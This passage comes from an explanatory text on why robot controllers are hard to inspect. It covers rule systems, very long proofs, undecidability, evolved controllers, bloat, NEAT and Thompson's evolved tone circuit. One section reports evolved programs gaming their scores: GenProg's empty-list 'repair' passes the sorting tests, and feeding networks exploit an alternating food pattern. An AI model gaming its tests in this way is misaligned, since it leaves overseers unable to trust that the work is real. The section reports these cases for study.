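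McDermott's team limited the problem by grouping R1's rules according to the part of the job they handled. In 1980 they also rewrote the whole program in about four person-months, cutting it from 750 rules to 500 even though the new version could do more. McDermott thought programmers had to build such a system piece by piece, but that this tended to make it "convoluted" and harder to understand.

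R1 remained easy to add to. Later that year, programmers added two major abilities that nobody had planned for and hardly had to change the existing rules. By 1987, however, R1 had 6,200 rules, and if half of them changed every year, its engineers were changing about 12 every working day. Soloway and colleagues report that R1 still performed satisfactorily but was becoming harder to modify. Digital had developed a new rule language, RIME, and was rewriting the program in it. Soloway and colleagues assessed how far RIME might make maintenance easier, which is weaker evidence than a record of several years' use.

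### A derivation too long to read

A program can also follow a small set of clear rules through so many steps that no person could read them all. This is most likely when it concludes that something is impossible. A robot's planning software can display a safe route if it finds one, but to prove that none exists, it may have to rule out an enormous number of possibilities.

An extreme example comes from mathematics. In *Solving and Verifying the Boolean Pythagorean Triples Problem* (2016), Heule, Kullmann and Marek asked whether every whole number could be coloured red or blue so that no set of three numbers such as 3, 4 and 5, where 3² + 4² = 5², is all one colour.

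The whole numbers from 1 to 7,824 can each be coloured red or blue so that no three numbers satisfying a² + b² = c² all have the same colour. One such colouring proves this, and a simple program can check it. The numbers from 1 to 7,825 cannot be coloured this way. There are 2⁷⁸²⁵ ways to colour them, a number with 2,356 digits, so no computer could try them one by one. "Solving and Verifying the Boolean Pythagorean Triples Problem via Cube-and-Conquer" translates the question into a logical formula and uses software that rules out large groups of colourings at once. The computation took about two days on 800 processor cores and produced a proof of almost 200 terabytes.

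If each byte were a printed character, someone reading 25 characters a second without a break would need about 250,000 years to finish the proof. They could understand any individual step, but they would not find a short reason why the colouring fails at 7,825 instead of some other number.

The remedy was to check the proof with another program. Heule and colleagues also published a compressed version of 68 gigabytes, from which anybody with enough computing power can reconstruct the original. In *Formally Verifying the Solution to the Boolean Pythagorean Triples Problem* (2019), Cruz-Filipe, Marques-Silva and Schneider-Kamp built a checking program, proved it correct, and verified the translation from the mathematical question to the formula. A sceptic therefore no longer has to trust the software that found the proof.

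A checked proof establishes that the answer is correct, but a technician wants to know more than that. If a hospital robot would not move because it had found no safe route, the proof would show that the planning software had not overlooked one. The technician would still not know which chair or other obstacle to move. Some logical software can pick out a smaller group of conditions that conflict on their own, such as a closed door and a rule that the robot must stay half a metre from the wall. If the group is small enough to read, the technician can see what to change.

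### No general method predicts every program

A technician can, in principle, trace any run that has already happened. Predicting what a program will do is harder, and there is a mathematical limit to how well anybody can do it. In a result that goes back to Alan Turing's work in 1936, mathematicians proved that no general method can decide whether an arbitrary program will eventually stop or run forever. This is the *halting problem*, and the proof takes four steps:

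1. Suppose somebody has written a perfect checker. Given any program and its input, it always reports correctly whether the program will stop.
2. Use this checker to write another program, called Contrary. Contrary receives the text of a program and runs the checker to find out whether that program would stop if it received its own text as input.
3. If the checker's answer is "it stops", Contrary runs forever. If the answer is "it runs forever", Contrary stops.
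4. Now give Contrary its own text. If the checker's answer is that Contrary stops, it runs forever, and if the answer is that it runs forever, it stops. The checker is wrong in both cases, so a perfect checker cannot exist.

In 1953, the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published a much broader result, known as *Rice's theorem*. If a question about what programs compute has the answer yes for some programs and no for others, no general method can answer it correctly for every program.

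Suppose a hospital has a checker that can always tell whether a robot's controller will ever order the motors to run at full speed. An engineer wants to know whether another program, P, which cannot command the motors, will stop. The engineer writes a controller that runs P and then, if P stops, orders full speed. This controller orders full speed exactly when P stops, so the checker would solve the halting problem. Since that is impossible, the hospital cannot have such a checker. Rice's proof also uses a program that runs P first and then does something that would reveal whether P had stopped.

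The theorem concerns what a program does, so people can still count the program's rules. Engineers can also prove things about particular programs, as Dennis and colleagues did with the rescue robot. They can make this easier by avoiding loops that might run forever, or they can use checking software whose results are sometimes inconclusive.

Strictly speaking, the theorem does not apply to a real robot either, because a real robot has limited memory and therefore only a finite number of possible states. Without new input or random choices, it must eventually stop or return to an earlier state and repeat itself, so a checker could follow it until it did either. If the robot has sensors, the checker must also follow every possible reading from every state, but the number of cases is still finite.

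There are usually far too many states to check each one. A memory of just 300 bits has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible states, more than the estimated number of atoms in the observable universe, and an ordinary robot has billions of bits. Engineers can often group states or ignore those the robot can never reach, but even a small change can make a check much slower, as Bremner and colleagues found when they added a third option to their model.

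None of this gives engineers a reason to prefer neural networks. A simple network does the same number of calculations for every decision, so it is certain to stop, but it can still have far too many possible inputs to check one by one.

### Facts that come from a trained model

The corridor robot's trace ended at a sensor reading that the technician could check, and MYCIN's could end with an answer from a doctor. In many newer robots, the facts come from a neural network that has learned to recognise objects in camera images. Suppose the corridor robot has such a network, which gives each image a score for how likely it is to contain an obstacle. The log might look like this:

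```
Image:    frame 20417
Network:  obstacle ahead (score 0.62, threshold 0.50)
Rule 2:   turn left
```

The technician opens the saved image and sees an empty, shiny floor. The rule worked correctly, but the network gave it a wrong score. The trace stops at that score, so the technician still does not know whether the reflection, the lighting or a mark on the floor raised it, and cannot predict whether the robot will turn left in the next corridor.

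Athalye, Kumar and colleagues describe a more advanced combination in *From Pixels to Predicates* (2025). Their robot starts with a set of basic skills and a few short demonstrations of how to use them. A vision-language model, a large neural network trained on images and text, generates statements about the surroundings that might matter for the task. Another program selects a few of these statements and learns how each skill changes whether they are true. When the robot receives a new goal, the model uses camera images to classify each statement as true or false, and planning software searches for a sequence of skills to reach the goal. In simulated and real-world tests, the robot could solve longer tasks than those in the demonstrations, with new objects and goals.

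A technician can read the plan and see what was assumed before each action and what the action was expected to change. But those assumptions depend on the network. In practice, "the table is clear" means only that the network classified the image as showing a clear table. If the network regularly misses drinking glasses, a logically valid plan can still have the robot put a tray down on top of one.

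In March 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the collision, then classified her at different times as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Whenever the classification changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. Investigators could identify this design flaw from the log, and engineers could correct it. But a list of classifications and times does not show why the classification kept changing.

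Engineers can rely less on a network by adding a different kind of sensor. For example, a laser rangefinder might show that the corridor is empty, and a rule could make the robot slow down whenever the laser and the camera disagree. Engineers can also test the network on thousands of pictures of shiny floors. They would learn how often it makes the mistake, which would help them decide whether to use the robot in a particular hospital, but they would not learn why it makes the mistake.

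### What readable rules still make possible

People can still read a rule and disagree with it. The age limit in the tetracycline rule is 8 in Clancey's study of MYCIN but 7 in his 1993 notes. A pharmacist could notice the difference, look up the right age and change one digit. A neural network would probably have no single weight to change.

Correcting the rule might have side effects if other rules depended on it, but engineers would know exactly what they had changed and could rerun old cases to look for new mistakes. During R1's formal test, Digital sent the errors back after every ten orders. McDermott and an engineer at Digital corrected them, and R1 tried the failed orders again with the next ten.

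Software can also search a set of rules for duplicates, contradictions and situations that no rule covers. These checks, like the proofs about the rescue robot, are still useful when a robot gets its facts from a neural network, because they help a technician tell whether a mistake came from a faulty rule or from the network.

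## How evolution produces a controller that nobody wrote

To evolve a controller, an engineer needs a way to write down possible controllers and score how well each performs, but does not need to know what a good controller would contain. *Robot Evolution* (Eiben, Ellers and colleagues, 2021) calls this "second order engineering" because people build a system that builds the robot.

### The steps of the algorithm

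1. The engineer chooses a form for the genome, which is the string, tree or list of numbers that describes one controller.
2. Software creates an initial population, often a hundred or more genomes filled in at random.
3. It builds a controller from each genome and runs it in a trial, usually in simulation.
4. It gives each controller a fitness score based on what the robot did in the trial.
5. It selects parents, giving genomes with higher scores a better chance.
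6. It combines part of one parent's genome with part of another's, which is called crossover.
7. It makes a few random changes to the result, which are called mutations.
8. It returns to step 3 with the new genomes and repeats the cycle until a controller scores well enough or the time runs out.

Evolutionary algorithms have many variations. In the cycle that Bongard (2013) describes for robots, the software deletes the low scorers and makes slightly altered copies of the rest, without crossover. On Picbreeder, a website for evolving pictures, users choose the parents themselves.

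*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) compares selection by score to horse breeding. A breeder can mate the fastest horses without knowing which genes make them fast, and an engineer can likewise breed walking robots by measuring only how far each one gets before it falls.

### Evolving the corridor robot

A table can fully control the corridor robot by assigning one of its four actions to each of its eight possible situations. Each action takes two bits (00 for forward, 01 for left, 10 for right and 11 for stop), so the table fits into a 16-bit genome. A computer could test all 65,536 (2¹⁶) possible genomes, but the example is small enough to show every step of evolution.

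Suppose an engineer has recorded 20 sets of sensor readings in one hospital corridor. Software presents each set to every controller and awards a point for each useful response. When the way ahead is clear, the useful response is to go forward, or to stop if the battery is low. When there is an obstacle ahead, the useful response is to turn towards a free side, and in this corridor the right side was always free. Letting the robot drive would be more realistic, because each action would affect the next reading, but the scores would be harder to check by hand.

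| Row | Obstacle ahead | Obstacle left | Battery low | Times in trial | Parent A | Parent B | Eventual winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No | No | 8 | Forward | Forward | Forward |
| 2 | No | No | Yes | 2 | Forward | Left | Stop |
| 3 | No | Yes | No | 4 | Forward | Left | Forward |
| 4 | No | Yes | Yes | 1 | Stop | Forward | Stop |
| 5 | Yes | No | No | 3 | Forward | Right | Right |
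| 6 | Yes | No | Yes | 0 | Left | Forward | Forward |
| 7 | Yes | Yes | No | 2 | Left | Stop | Right |
| 8 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 0 | Stop | Right | Right |
| Score | | | | | 13 | 11 | 20 |

Parent A scores its 13 points in rows 1, 3 and 4, and parent B scores its 11 in rows 1 and 5. The software cuts both genomes after row 4 and joins the first half of A to the second half of B. It then flips a randomly chosen bit, the fourteenth, which changes row 7 from "stop" to "turn right".

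```
Parent A                00 00 00 11 00 01 01 11   score 13
Parent B                00 01 01 00 10 00 11 10   score 11
Child after crossover   00 00 00 11 10 00 11 10   score 16
Child after mutation    00 00 00 11 10 00 10 10   score 18
```

The child still loses two points in row 2, where it drives on with a low battery. Changing "forward" (00) to "stop" (11) requires flipping two bits. After the first flip the robot turns instead, which scores the same as driving on, so the total stays at 18 until a later mutation flips the other bit and raises it to 20 out of 20.

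### What the winning table leaves out

A technician can read all eight rows of the winning controller in under a minute and look up what the robot will do in any situation, so evolution alone does not make a controller a black box.

The technician will also notice that row 6 is dangerous. If there is an obstacle ahead, the left side is clear and the battery is low, the robot drives straight at the obstacle. This situation never occurred in the trial, so the action had no effect on the score. Row 5 is harder to judge. The winner turns right at an obstacle, while the hand-written rules for the same robot turn it left. Turning right worked in the trial because the right side was always free. The robot has no sensor on that side, so in a corridor with a wall or beds on the right, it could hit them. The table doesn't show that row 5 may suit only the corridor where the engineer took the readings.

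Of the 65,536 possible controllers, 32 score 20, because two actions work in row 5 and the choice of action in rows 6 and 8 doesn't affect the score. Fourteen of these 32 drive at an obstacle in at least one of the two untested situations, yet they score the same as the other 18.

With 20 yes-or-no sensors, the table would have 1,048,576 rows. Reading one row a second would take 12 days nonstop, and a trial of 10,000 decisions would test less than 1% of the rows. A person could cover the same situations with a short list of rules, because a rule such as "if there is an obstacle ahead, turn left" uses only one sensor and so covers half the table. An evolved table can be summarised this way only if rows with similar sensor readings happen to give the same action, and nothing ensures that for the untested rows.

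The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell teaches evolution with a table of intermediate size. Her simulated robot, Robby, collects cans on a grid and can see its own square and the four next to it. Each of these five squares may be empty, contain a can or be a wall, so the table has 3⁵, or 243, rows. In a lecture on Complexity Explorer, a teaching website, Mitchell points out that some of these situations can never occur. For example, Robby cannot have a wall in all five squares, but the genome still contains an action for that case.

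Mitchell's own strategy for Robby averaged 346 points out of a possible 500 or so, and an evolved one averaged 486. One of the evolved strategy's better tricks looks like a mistake. When Robby has a can in its own square and more cans on both sides, it may move on without picking up the can in its square. Robby has no memory, so if it cleared the middle square first and then went left, nothing would lead it back to the can on the right. The can left in the middle acts as a marker. Someone who read that row alone would probably want to correct it, because the reason for it depends on what other rows make Robby do next. In another Complexity Explorer lecture, Mitchell says that the results of evolution are hard to analyse even in a case this simple.

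### High scores by unforeseen routes

Engineers can also be wrong about what their own score rewards. Lehman and colleagues collected first-hand accounts of this from researchers who work with evolutionary algorithms.

GenProg evolves repairs for faulty programs and scores each repair by how many tests the repaired program passes. Researchers gave it a program that sometimes failed to sort numbers correctly, and their tests checked whether the output was in order. GenProg produced a version that always returned an empty list, which passed because an empty list contains nothing out of order.

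In another experiment, Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune evolved neural networks to learn which objects were safe to eat. They changed the safe objects in every generation, so that each network would have to learn from reward and punishment during its own lifetime. Some networks scored very well even though they had almost no connections and ignored most of their sensory input. The researchers found that they had always alternated food and poison, so a network could choose correctly by reversing whatever had happened last time, without identifying the object. They fixed this by presenting the objects in random order.

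Anyone who reads the repaired sorting program or runs it on a list can see what is wrong with it. The feeding networks are more troubling for an inspector because they made correct choices throughout the trial. Their structure revealed the shortcut because it was too simple for the job. A network with many spare connections could have used the same shortcut without raising suspicion.

An unforeseen solution can also be better than the expected one. Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved connections for small robots with two light sensors and two wheels. They wondered whether the search would produce a well-known design, in which each sensor drives the opposite wheel and the robot steers gently towards the light. Many of their robots spun towards it instead. Spinning still worked at high speed, when the classic design failed, and it was less sensitive to differences between individual robots.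 They also found that a very large share of possible genomes produced spinning, while the classic design needed a delicate balance that few genomes had. The search may have led to spinning partly because it was so easy to find.

These stories do not show how often such things happen, because Lehman and colleagues asked researchers for surprising cases and published 32, chosen from 90 submissions. They do think the most common kind of surprise in the field is probably a mismatch between what researchers meant to select for and what they actually selected for.

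### Why selection ignores readability

The trial tests only the robot's behaviour. Two controllers that behave identically get the same score, even if one is a readable list of rules and the other is too tangled to follow. Eiben and colleagues call selection "blind" because it favours whatever works best at the task, regardless of other consequences. They are concerned about robots that might damage property to get materials, but unreadable controllers are another consequence that selection does not penalise.

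Human programmers usually divide a program into parts with separate jobs, partly because they could not otherwise keep track of it. *The evolutionary origins of modularity* (Clune, Mouret and Lipson, 2013) tested whether evolution would also produce such divisions without direct selection for them. The networks received a pattern of eight pixels and had to report whether a target shape appeared in both the left half and the right half. The obvious design examines each half separately and then combines the two answers.

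The researchers ran 50 trials of 25,000 generations each, selecting networks only for correct answers. They split each winning network into two groups of units, choosing the split with the fewest connections between the groups relative to chance. This never put the left and right inputs in different groups. In another set of trials, they also favored networks with less wiring, and the split separated the inputs in 56% of trials. The typical winning network in this set answered every pattern correctly, compared with 98% of patterns for the typical network selected on performance alone.

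Clune and colleagues also searched for the best network at each level of wiring and separation. They found both tangled and orderly networks that performed perfectly, so selecting for performance alone does not move the search away from tangled ones. *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy* (2015) reports a similar result for networks built of modules within modules. These networks did not evolve without a cost for connections, even when the task had the same structure.

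These experiments didn't test whether people could understand the networks. Separate groups of units should help an investigator, who could study the left half of the problem without the right, but each group might still be hard to understand. Selection for performance alone still doesn't favor this separation, and the engineer gets around that by also selecting for less wiring.

### How evolved programs fill with dead code

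Changes that don't affect the score can accumulate because nothing removes them. In the 16-bit table, they only replace one action with another in a row that the trial never tests. In genetic programming, both the genome and the amount of useless material in it can grow.

Genetic programming usually stores a program as a tree, with operations where the branches meet and numbers or sensor readings at the tips. Crossover swaps a branch of one tree for a branch of another, which may be larger. Suppose a robot should drive faster when it has more room, so its speed should equal *d*, the distance to the nearest obstacle. A search might produce this:

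speed = d + 0 × (3 × b − d)

Here *b* is the battery charge. It doesn't affect the robot's speed, though a reader might think it does. Everything in the brackets is multiplied by zero, so the program behaves exactly like "speed = d". Researchers call the growth of such programs *bloat*.

Langdon and Poli (1997), in *Fitness Causes Bloat*, studied it in programs that steer a simulated ant along a trail of food. They compared runs with and without selection by score and concluded that selection causes the growth. Their explanation has three steps:

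1. After a while, the search rarely finds anything better, so most of the new programs that survive have the same score as their parents.
2. The search then wanders at random among different ways of writing equally good programs.
3. There are many more long ways of writing a given program than short ones, so the programs tend to become longer.

The third step is easy to check with *d*. If a program may contain only *d*, *b*, plus and minus, it can write *d* in one way using a single quantity, in 12 ways using three quantities, such as (*b* + *d*) − *b* and *d* − (*b* − *b*), and in 840 ways using five. A search that chose among these at random would almost always return a long one.

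Other researchers think that dead code spreads because it protects the code that matters. If each copy of a program receives one random change, a program with only two instructions, both working, will always have one of them altered. If it also carries 18 useless instructions, the change will miss the working ones nine times out of ten. In *The Struggle for Existence* (2023), a short program dominated a population for 20,000 generations before longer versions that executed the same instructions displaced it. The researchers also changed how mutation worked so that extra length no longer shielded those instructions, and they interpret the outcome as support for this explanation.

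Both explanations could be true, since long versions could be both more numerous and better protected. Under either one, a technician cannot reliably judge how complicated an evolved program's behaviour is from its length.

Dead code can be removed. *On the Nature of the Phenotype in Tree Genetic Programming* (Banzhaf and Bakurov, 2024) describes software that finds branches of a tree whose results always match and replaces the larger with the smaller. It treats X + X + X and 3 × X as the same, for example. On five sets of real data, the shortened programs were on average a half to a third of the original length. Also allowing replacements that gave only similar results made the programs 10 to 20 times shorter, but the best ones lost accuracy. In one case the roughest versions consisted of a single item and were of little use.

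The software compares the branches by running them on the training examples. A branch that matters only in a rare situation could therefore look dead if no example contained that situation, just as row 6 of the robot's table looked harmless in the trial. Banzhaf and Bakurov consider genetic programming much more transparent than deep neural networks, with some reason, because a reader can at least recognise the operations and the names of the inputs. But an ordinary search doesn't produce the shortened program that the reader needs. Some later methods give short programs a better score from the start.

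### What a reader can see in each kind of genome

How much a reader can learn from a genome depends mostly on what it describes. The corridor robot's 16 bits are readable because each pair stands for an action in a known situation. Other researchers have used bit strings to record which units of a neural network are connected, and decoding such a string yields only a wiring diagram.

| Genome | What a reader can see | What remains unclear |
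|---|---|---|
| Bits describing a table of actions | The action in every situation | Why the action is there, and whether a trial ever tested it |
| Program tree | The operations and the sensor readings they use | Which branches affect the result |
| Weights of a fixed network | The strength of every connection | What the units in the middle respond to |
| A network that grows | The connections, their strengths and the order in which they appeared | What each added unit contributes |

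The simplest way to evolve a neural network is to fix its layout and let the genome list the weights. A weight's position in the list reveals little, because an engineer could rearrange the units in the middle of the network, along with their connections, without changing the network's behaviour. Fifty units can be arranged in about 3 × 10⁶⁴ orders, so two networks that work the same way can have genomes that look unrelated.

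This also causes trouble for crossover. Suppose two parents each have units that do jobs A, B and C, but one stores them in the order A, B, C and the other in the order C, B, A. A child might inherit units for C, B and C, and have none for A.

In 2002, Kenneth Stanley and Risto Miikkulainen of the University of Texas at Austin published NEAT (NeuroEvolution of Augmenting Topologies), a method that deals with this problem and also lets the network grow. *Evolving Neural Networks through Augmenting Topologies* explains that every network starts with its inputs connected directly to its outputs. Some mutations adjust weights. Others add a connection between two existing units, or put a new unit in the middle of a connection. When NEAT inserts a unit, it switches off the old connection and replaces it with two new ones. The connection into the new unit has a weight of 1 and the one out of it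 keeps the old weight, so the network's behaviour changes only slightly at first.

NEAT gives each new connection a serial number, which its descendants keep. During crossover, it uses these numbers to match connections that come from the same ancestor. It also groups similar networks into species that compete mainly among themselves. This protects new units, which usually lower the score until later mutations adjust their weights and would otherwise disappear before they became useful.

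Stanley and Miikkulainen tested NEAT on a small logic problem, in which a network must answer yes if exactly one of its two inputs is on. The smallest network that can do this has one unit between the inputs and the output. NEAT succeeded in all 100 runs, after testing an average of 4,755 networks. Its solutions had an average of 2.35 middle units, which is few enough to draw by hand but more than twice the minimum. Stanley and Miikkulainen write that the additions in NEAT are always justified, by which they mean that an addition survives only if it proves useful in the trials. That kind of justification doesn't explain what a particular unit is for, which a technician inspecting the network might need to know.

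### Why a record of ancestors is not a reason

An engineer can save every genome, score, crossover and mutation in a run. NEAT's serial numbers already record the order in which the connections appeared. But someone with the complete record still might not be able to explain the final controller.

For the corridor robot, the record would show that row 7 is set to "turn right" because a mutation flipped the fourteenth bit, after which the score rose from 16 to 18. From this the technician could learn that the change helped in the trial, and they could replay the trial to find the two readings where it did.

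The record is much less helpful for row 5. The child inherited "turn right" from parent B, and if the technician traced that action back through earlier generations, they might find only that the software had chosen it at random for the initial population. The record is even less helpful for row 6. Its action, "go forward", earned no points but was copied from parent B because it was in the same half of the genome as row 5, which earned three. Geneticists call this *hitchhiking*, and Banzhaf and Bakurov note that researchers have found it in genetic programming as well as in simpler genomes.

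Swartout's XPLAIN could justify the medical software it generated because it recorded the medical facts and principles it had used. An evolutionary record consists of random changes and scores, which show that a controller did better than its rivals but not which feature of the corridor made the difference.

A feature's origin can be misleading. According to Mitchell's Complexity Explorer lecture, Robby's habit of leaving cans behind began as a handicap, because the robot ran out of time before it had collected them all. Later generations left cans only where doing so helped. An investigator who looked only at the habit's first appearance would see the handicap and miss the later benefit.

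An investigator can still use the record to decide where to look. If a behaviour first appeared after a particular mutation, the part that changed is a good place to start, and an early version may be simpler than the final one. Investigators used an ancestor in this way when they studied a circuit that Adrian Thompson had evolved to distinguish two tones, but they also had to measure the circuit itself.

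## Taking apart an evolved circuit and an evolved neural controller

At the University of Sussex in the 1990s, Adrian Thompson evolved a circuit that tells two tones apart. In 1999, he and his colleague Paul Layzell published an analysis that explained most of what the circuit does, though people still mention it as a device that works without anybody knowing how. Anyone inspecting an evolved robot controller would face the same difficulties and could use the same methods, although this circuit did not control a robot.

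### A circuit with no clock

Thompson's *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (1997) describes evolving a circuit on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip made of small electronic cells that software can set up and connect in different ways. The circuit evolved in one corner of the chip, 10 cells wide and 10 cells high. Each cell could compute a simple function of signals from its four neighbours, pass signals straight through, or do both at once. Specifying one cell took 18 bits, so the genome was a string of 1,800 bits.

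The input was a square wave, a signal that switches between a high and a low voltage, at either 1 kHz or 10 kHz (1,000 or 10,000 cycles a second). The output had to stay at 5 volts for one tone and 0 volts for the other. With a clock, the circuit could easily have told the tones apart by counting the ticks in each cycle, but Thompson provided no clock and no parts outside the chip that could have served as a timer. A signal takes less than 5 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) to cross a cell, while one cycle of the slower tone lasts a millisecond, at least 200,000 times as long.

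The evolutionary algorithm began with 50 random genomes. It loaded each one onto the real chip and applied ten half-second bursts, five of each tone, in random order. Electronics outside the chip added up the output voltage during each burst, and the score depended on the difference between the totals:

fitness ∝ | k₁ × (total for 1 kHz) − k₂ × (total for 10 kHz) |

Thompson chose the constants k₁ and k₂ so that a circuit that just copied its input to its output would score zero. The vertical bars mean that a negative difference counts the same as a positive one, so either tone could produce the high voltage. His earlier attempts had failed with a score based only on whether the output was above or below a threshold, which gave no credit for small improvements.

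The best circuit in the first generation produced 5 volts whatever the input. After 220 generations the best one was roughly copying the input, and by generation 650 its output differed between the two tones. By generation 3,500 the output looked right on an oscilloscope, apart from rare spikes, which disappeared at about generation 4,100. Thompson let the run continue to generation 5,000 and kept the best circuit from that generation. The whole run took about 250,000 tests of five seconds each, or two weeks.

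Engineers normally use this kind of chip for digital logic, in which each cell's output counts as either 0 or 1. That description is accurate only if they follow certain design rules. For example, a signal that loops from a cell's output back to its own input usually has to wait for the next clock tick, so that the cell has time to settle. The evolutionary algorithm followed no such rule, and the final circuit contains many loops. Thompson writes that some of the signals produced during evolution "would seem utterly absurd to a digital designer".

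### Finding the cells that matter

Thompson first traced every path that could carry a signal to the output and discarded everything else, which left about half of the circuit. To find out which cells the circuit needed, he then *clamped* cells, forcing each one's output to stay at 0 or 1, and checked whether the circuit still worked. Clamping is an example of an *intervention*, in which someone deliberately changes or disables an inner part to see how the behaviour is affected.

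A program picked a cell at random, clamped it and tested the circuit. If performance fell, the program released the cell. Otherwise it left the cell clamped and tried another, building up the largest set of cells the circuit could do without.

Disabling parts one at a time has several pitfalls, some of which researchers later demonstrated on an ordinary microprocessor. Thompson's problem was that clamping any one of the cells in the top left corner made too little difference for the program to detect, although clamping all of them made a noticeable difference. He had to check these cells himself, watching the oscilloscope for several minutes at a time in case an occasional spike appeared.

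Thompson found that the circuit used only 32 cells. A few of the cells he could not clamp without changing the circuit's behaviour had no connected path to the output. He shaded these grey in his diagram, and they became known as the grey cells. When he clamped one in the top left corner, the output sometimes flickered or changed slightly late. Another, at the bottom right, had two active connections passing through it. Clamping the function it computed severely disrupted the circuit, even though no other cell used the result. Thompson suggested that the grey cells influenced their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling.

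A technician who read only the wiring diagram would have judged these cells unnecessary. The diagram correctly lists every intended connection, but the chip's designers left out physical effects that the circuit also depended on.

The circuit also depended on the chip's temperature and on where it was placed on the chip. It worked perfectly between about 26°C and 36°C, the range the chip had been exposed to during evolution. When Thompson heated the chip to 43°C, the output for the high tone became unsteady, as did the output for the low tone when he cooled it to 23.5°C. When he loaded the same genome into a different corner of the chip, its score fell by about 7%. Another circuit in the final population worked almost perfectly there, and after 100 more generations the algorithm had produced a perfect one.

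### Eight ways to investigate a circuit

Watching a circuit do its normal job usually reveals little about how it works. Any good tone discriminator gives one steady voltage for each tone, whatever its internal design. An investigator therefore has to measure signals inside the circuit or run it under unusual conditions. In their 1999 analysis, Thompson and Layzell listed eight tactics, some closer to neuroscience than to ordinary electronics.

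| Tactic | What it involves |
|---|---|
| Probing and abnormal conditions | Measuring inner signals, changing the input, temperature or supply voltage, and disabling or replacing parts |
| Mathematics | Applying electronics theory to any part that is simple enough |
| Simulation | Trying many variations quickly on a software model |
| Synthesis | Rebuilding the circuit from other components, where the signals are easier to reach |
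| Power consumption | Measuring the supply current to detect when voltages in the chip are changing |
| Electromagnetic emissions | Picking up rapid electrical changes with a radio receiver |
| Evolutionary history | Studying the first ancestor that showed the behaviour |
| Population diversity | Comparing slightly different circuits that all work well |

Measuring a signal always disturbs it a little, and routing it to a pin where an instrument can reach it may stop the circuit from working. In *The 'Evolvable Motherboard'*, Layzell (1998) writes that test equipment can reach only a small region of an FPGA, which is partly why he built a separate test board for hardware evolution experiments.

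### A circuit that is inactive while it measures

Thompson and Layzell started their own analysis from the cells that remained after clamping. They provisionally assumed that every cell was an ordinary logic gate and redrew the circuit as a logic diagram. They knew the circuit's loops made this assumption doubtful, but it led to an important discovery.

In many of the gates, one input could make the others irrelevant. An OR gate, for example, outputs 1 whenever any input is 1. When the circuit's input was high, a chain of such gates broke every loop in two of its three parts, A and B. Within 20 nanoseconds both parts settled into a fixed state and stayed there until the input went low again. The third part, C, contained a loop that could hold the output steady at either voltage.

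The researchers next found that the output changed only when the input fell from high to low. The circuit also did not need a continuous tone. The output went high after a single short pulse, such as the high half of a 10 kHz cycle, and low after a single long one, such as the high half of a 1 kHz cycle. In both cases it reached the right voltage within 200 nanoseconds of the end of the pulse.

A long pulse lasts 500 microseconds (millionths of a second) and a short one lasts 50. Parts A and B stop changing 20 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) after either pulse begins, and part C is steady too. Yet the circuit reacts according to the pulse's length as soon as the pulse ends, which was hard to explain.

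The logic diagram might have been wrong, so the researchers looked for hidden activity. The chip's power consumption fell to its resting level during a pulse. They also routed many internal signals to an external pin, one at a time. Some of these measurements disrupted the circuit, but the researchers observed at least one signal from every loop while the circuit was working correctly, and none changed during the pulse. Glitches, which are pulses too short for the instruments to detect, might still have been travelling round the loops, so the researchers built a small glitch detector from two cells on the chip. It found none.

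They then simulated the circuit, varying its delays and other electrical properties. The simulated circuit settled within a few tens of nanoseconds, as the real one did, but never distinguished the tones. They also built a physical copy out of separate chips, imitating the relative delays, but it failed too. These failures suggested that the circuit relied on a property of the original chip that neither copy reproduced.

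Finally, they went back through the evolutionary record to the first circuit that responded to frequency. Its output stayed low during a pulse, then oscillated at one of two speeds depending on how long the pulse had lasted. Its immediate predecessor always oscillated at the slower speed. The two circuits had identical logic diagrams, and the mutations had changed only details such as the source of an input that a cell did not use. This was further evidence against circulating glitches, since the loops had not changed.

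### What is known about the tone circuit

The ancestor showed the researchers what to look for in the final circuit, where they found similar oscillations in part A. Its operation can be set out in four steps:

1. The input goes high. Within 20 nanoseconds parts A and B settle into a fixed state, while part C holds the output steady.
2. While the input stays high, some property of the chip changes slowly. How far it changes depends on the length of the pulse.
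3. The input goes low. The loops in part A start working again and oscillate in one of two ways, depending on the state left by the second step.
4. Parts B and C use the first 100 nanoseconds of this oscillation to set the output. The loop in part C then holds it steady, even while the rest of the circuit continues to oscillate.

Thompson and Layzell understood the fourth step well enough to reproduce it in simulation. It depends on precise delays in the signals from part A to the other two parts. The grey cells all lie on or beside the paths of those signals. Altering the delays in the simulation had an effect similar to clamping the grey cells. The grey cells therefore seem to fine-tune the delays, which is why the output became less reliable without these cells.

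The second step remained unexplained. The researchers ruled out activity in the circuit, heat from the chip itself, and gates hovering between 0 and 1. They guessed that some unintended capacitance, a tendency of neighbouring parts to store electric charge, was slowly charging or discharging during the pulse, but could not confirm it.

Thompson and Layzell could still judge whether the circuit would keep working, which matters to an engineer who wants to use it. An evolutionary algorithm usually tests each candidate only briefly, for five seconds in this case. Some electronic circuits work normally for a long time and then suddenly change their behaviour without any outside cause, and a short test would miss this. In the tone circuit, however, the high half of each input cycle forces all the logic into the same fixed state, so earlier irregularities have little chance of building up. The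 researchers therefore considered such faults highly unlikely.

The unknown property in step 2 may weaken this argument because the reset doesn't fix it. If it carried over from one pulse to the next, errors could accumulate there. The single-pulse experiments make this less of a worry, since the circuit could recognise a pulse with as little as 200 nanoseconds of low input on either side. The reset also doesn't correct for temperature, ageing or differences between chips. The circuit worked less well when the researchers loaded it onto another chip of the same type.

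Thompson and Layzell analysed the circuit and understood its mechanism in some detail, although they did not identify one of the physical effects involved. Popular accounts mostly leave this analysis out. The magazine article *Creatures from primordial silicone* presents the story as a "mission impossible", and people in online discussions still ask whether anybody has analysed the circuit.

Xilinx, the manufacturer, stopped making the chip soon afterwards, and later chips used undocumented formats that made such experiments difficult. *Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA* (2022) describes how researchers used new open-source tools to evolve a tone discriminator on a modern chip. They could load more than 130 times as many circuits per second as in similar earlier attempts. An investigator would still have to analyse the new circuit separately, because it may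 not work in the same way as Thompson's.

### An agent that catches circles

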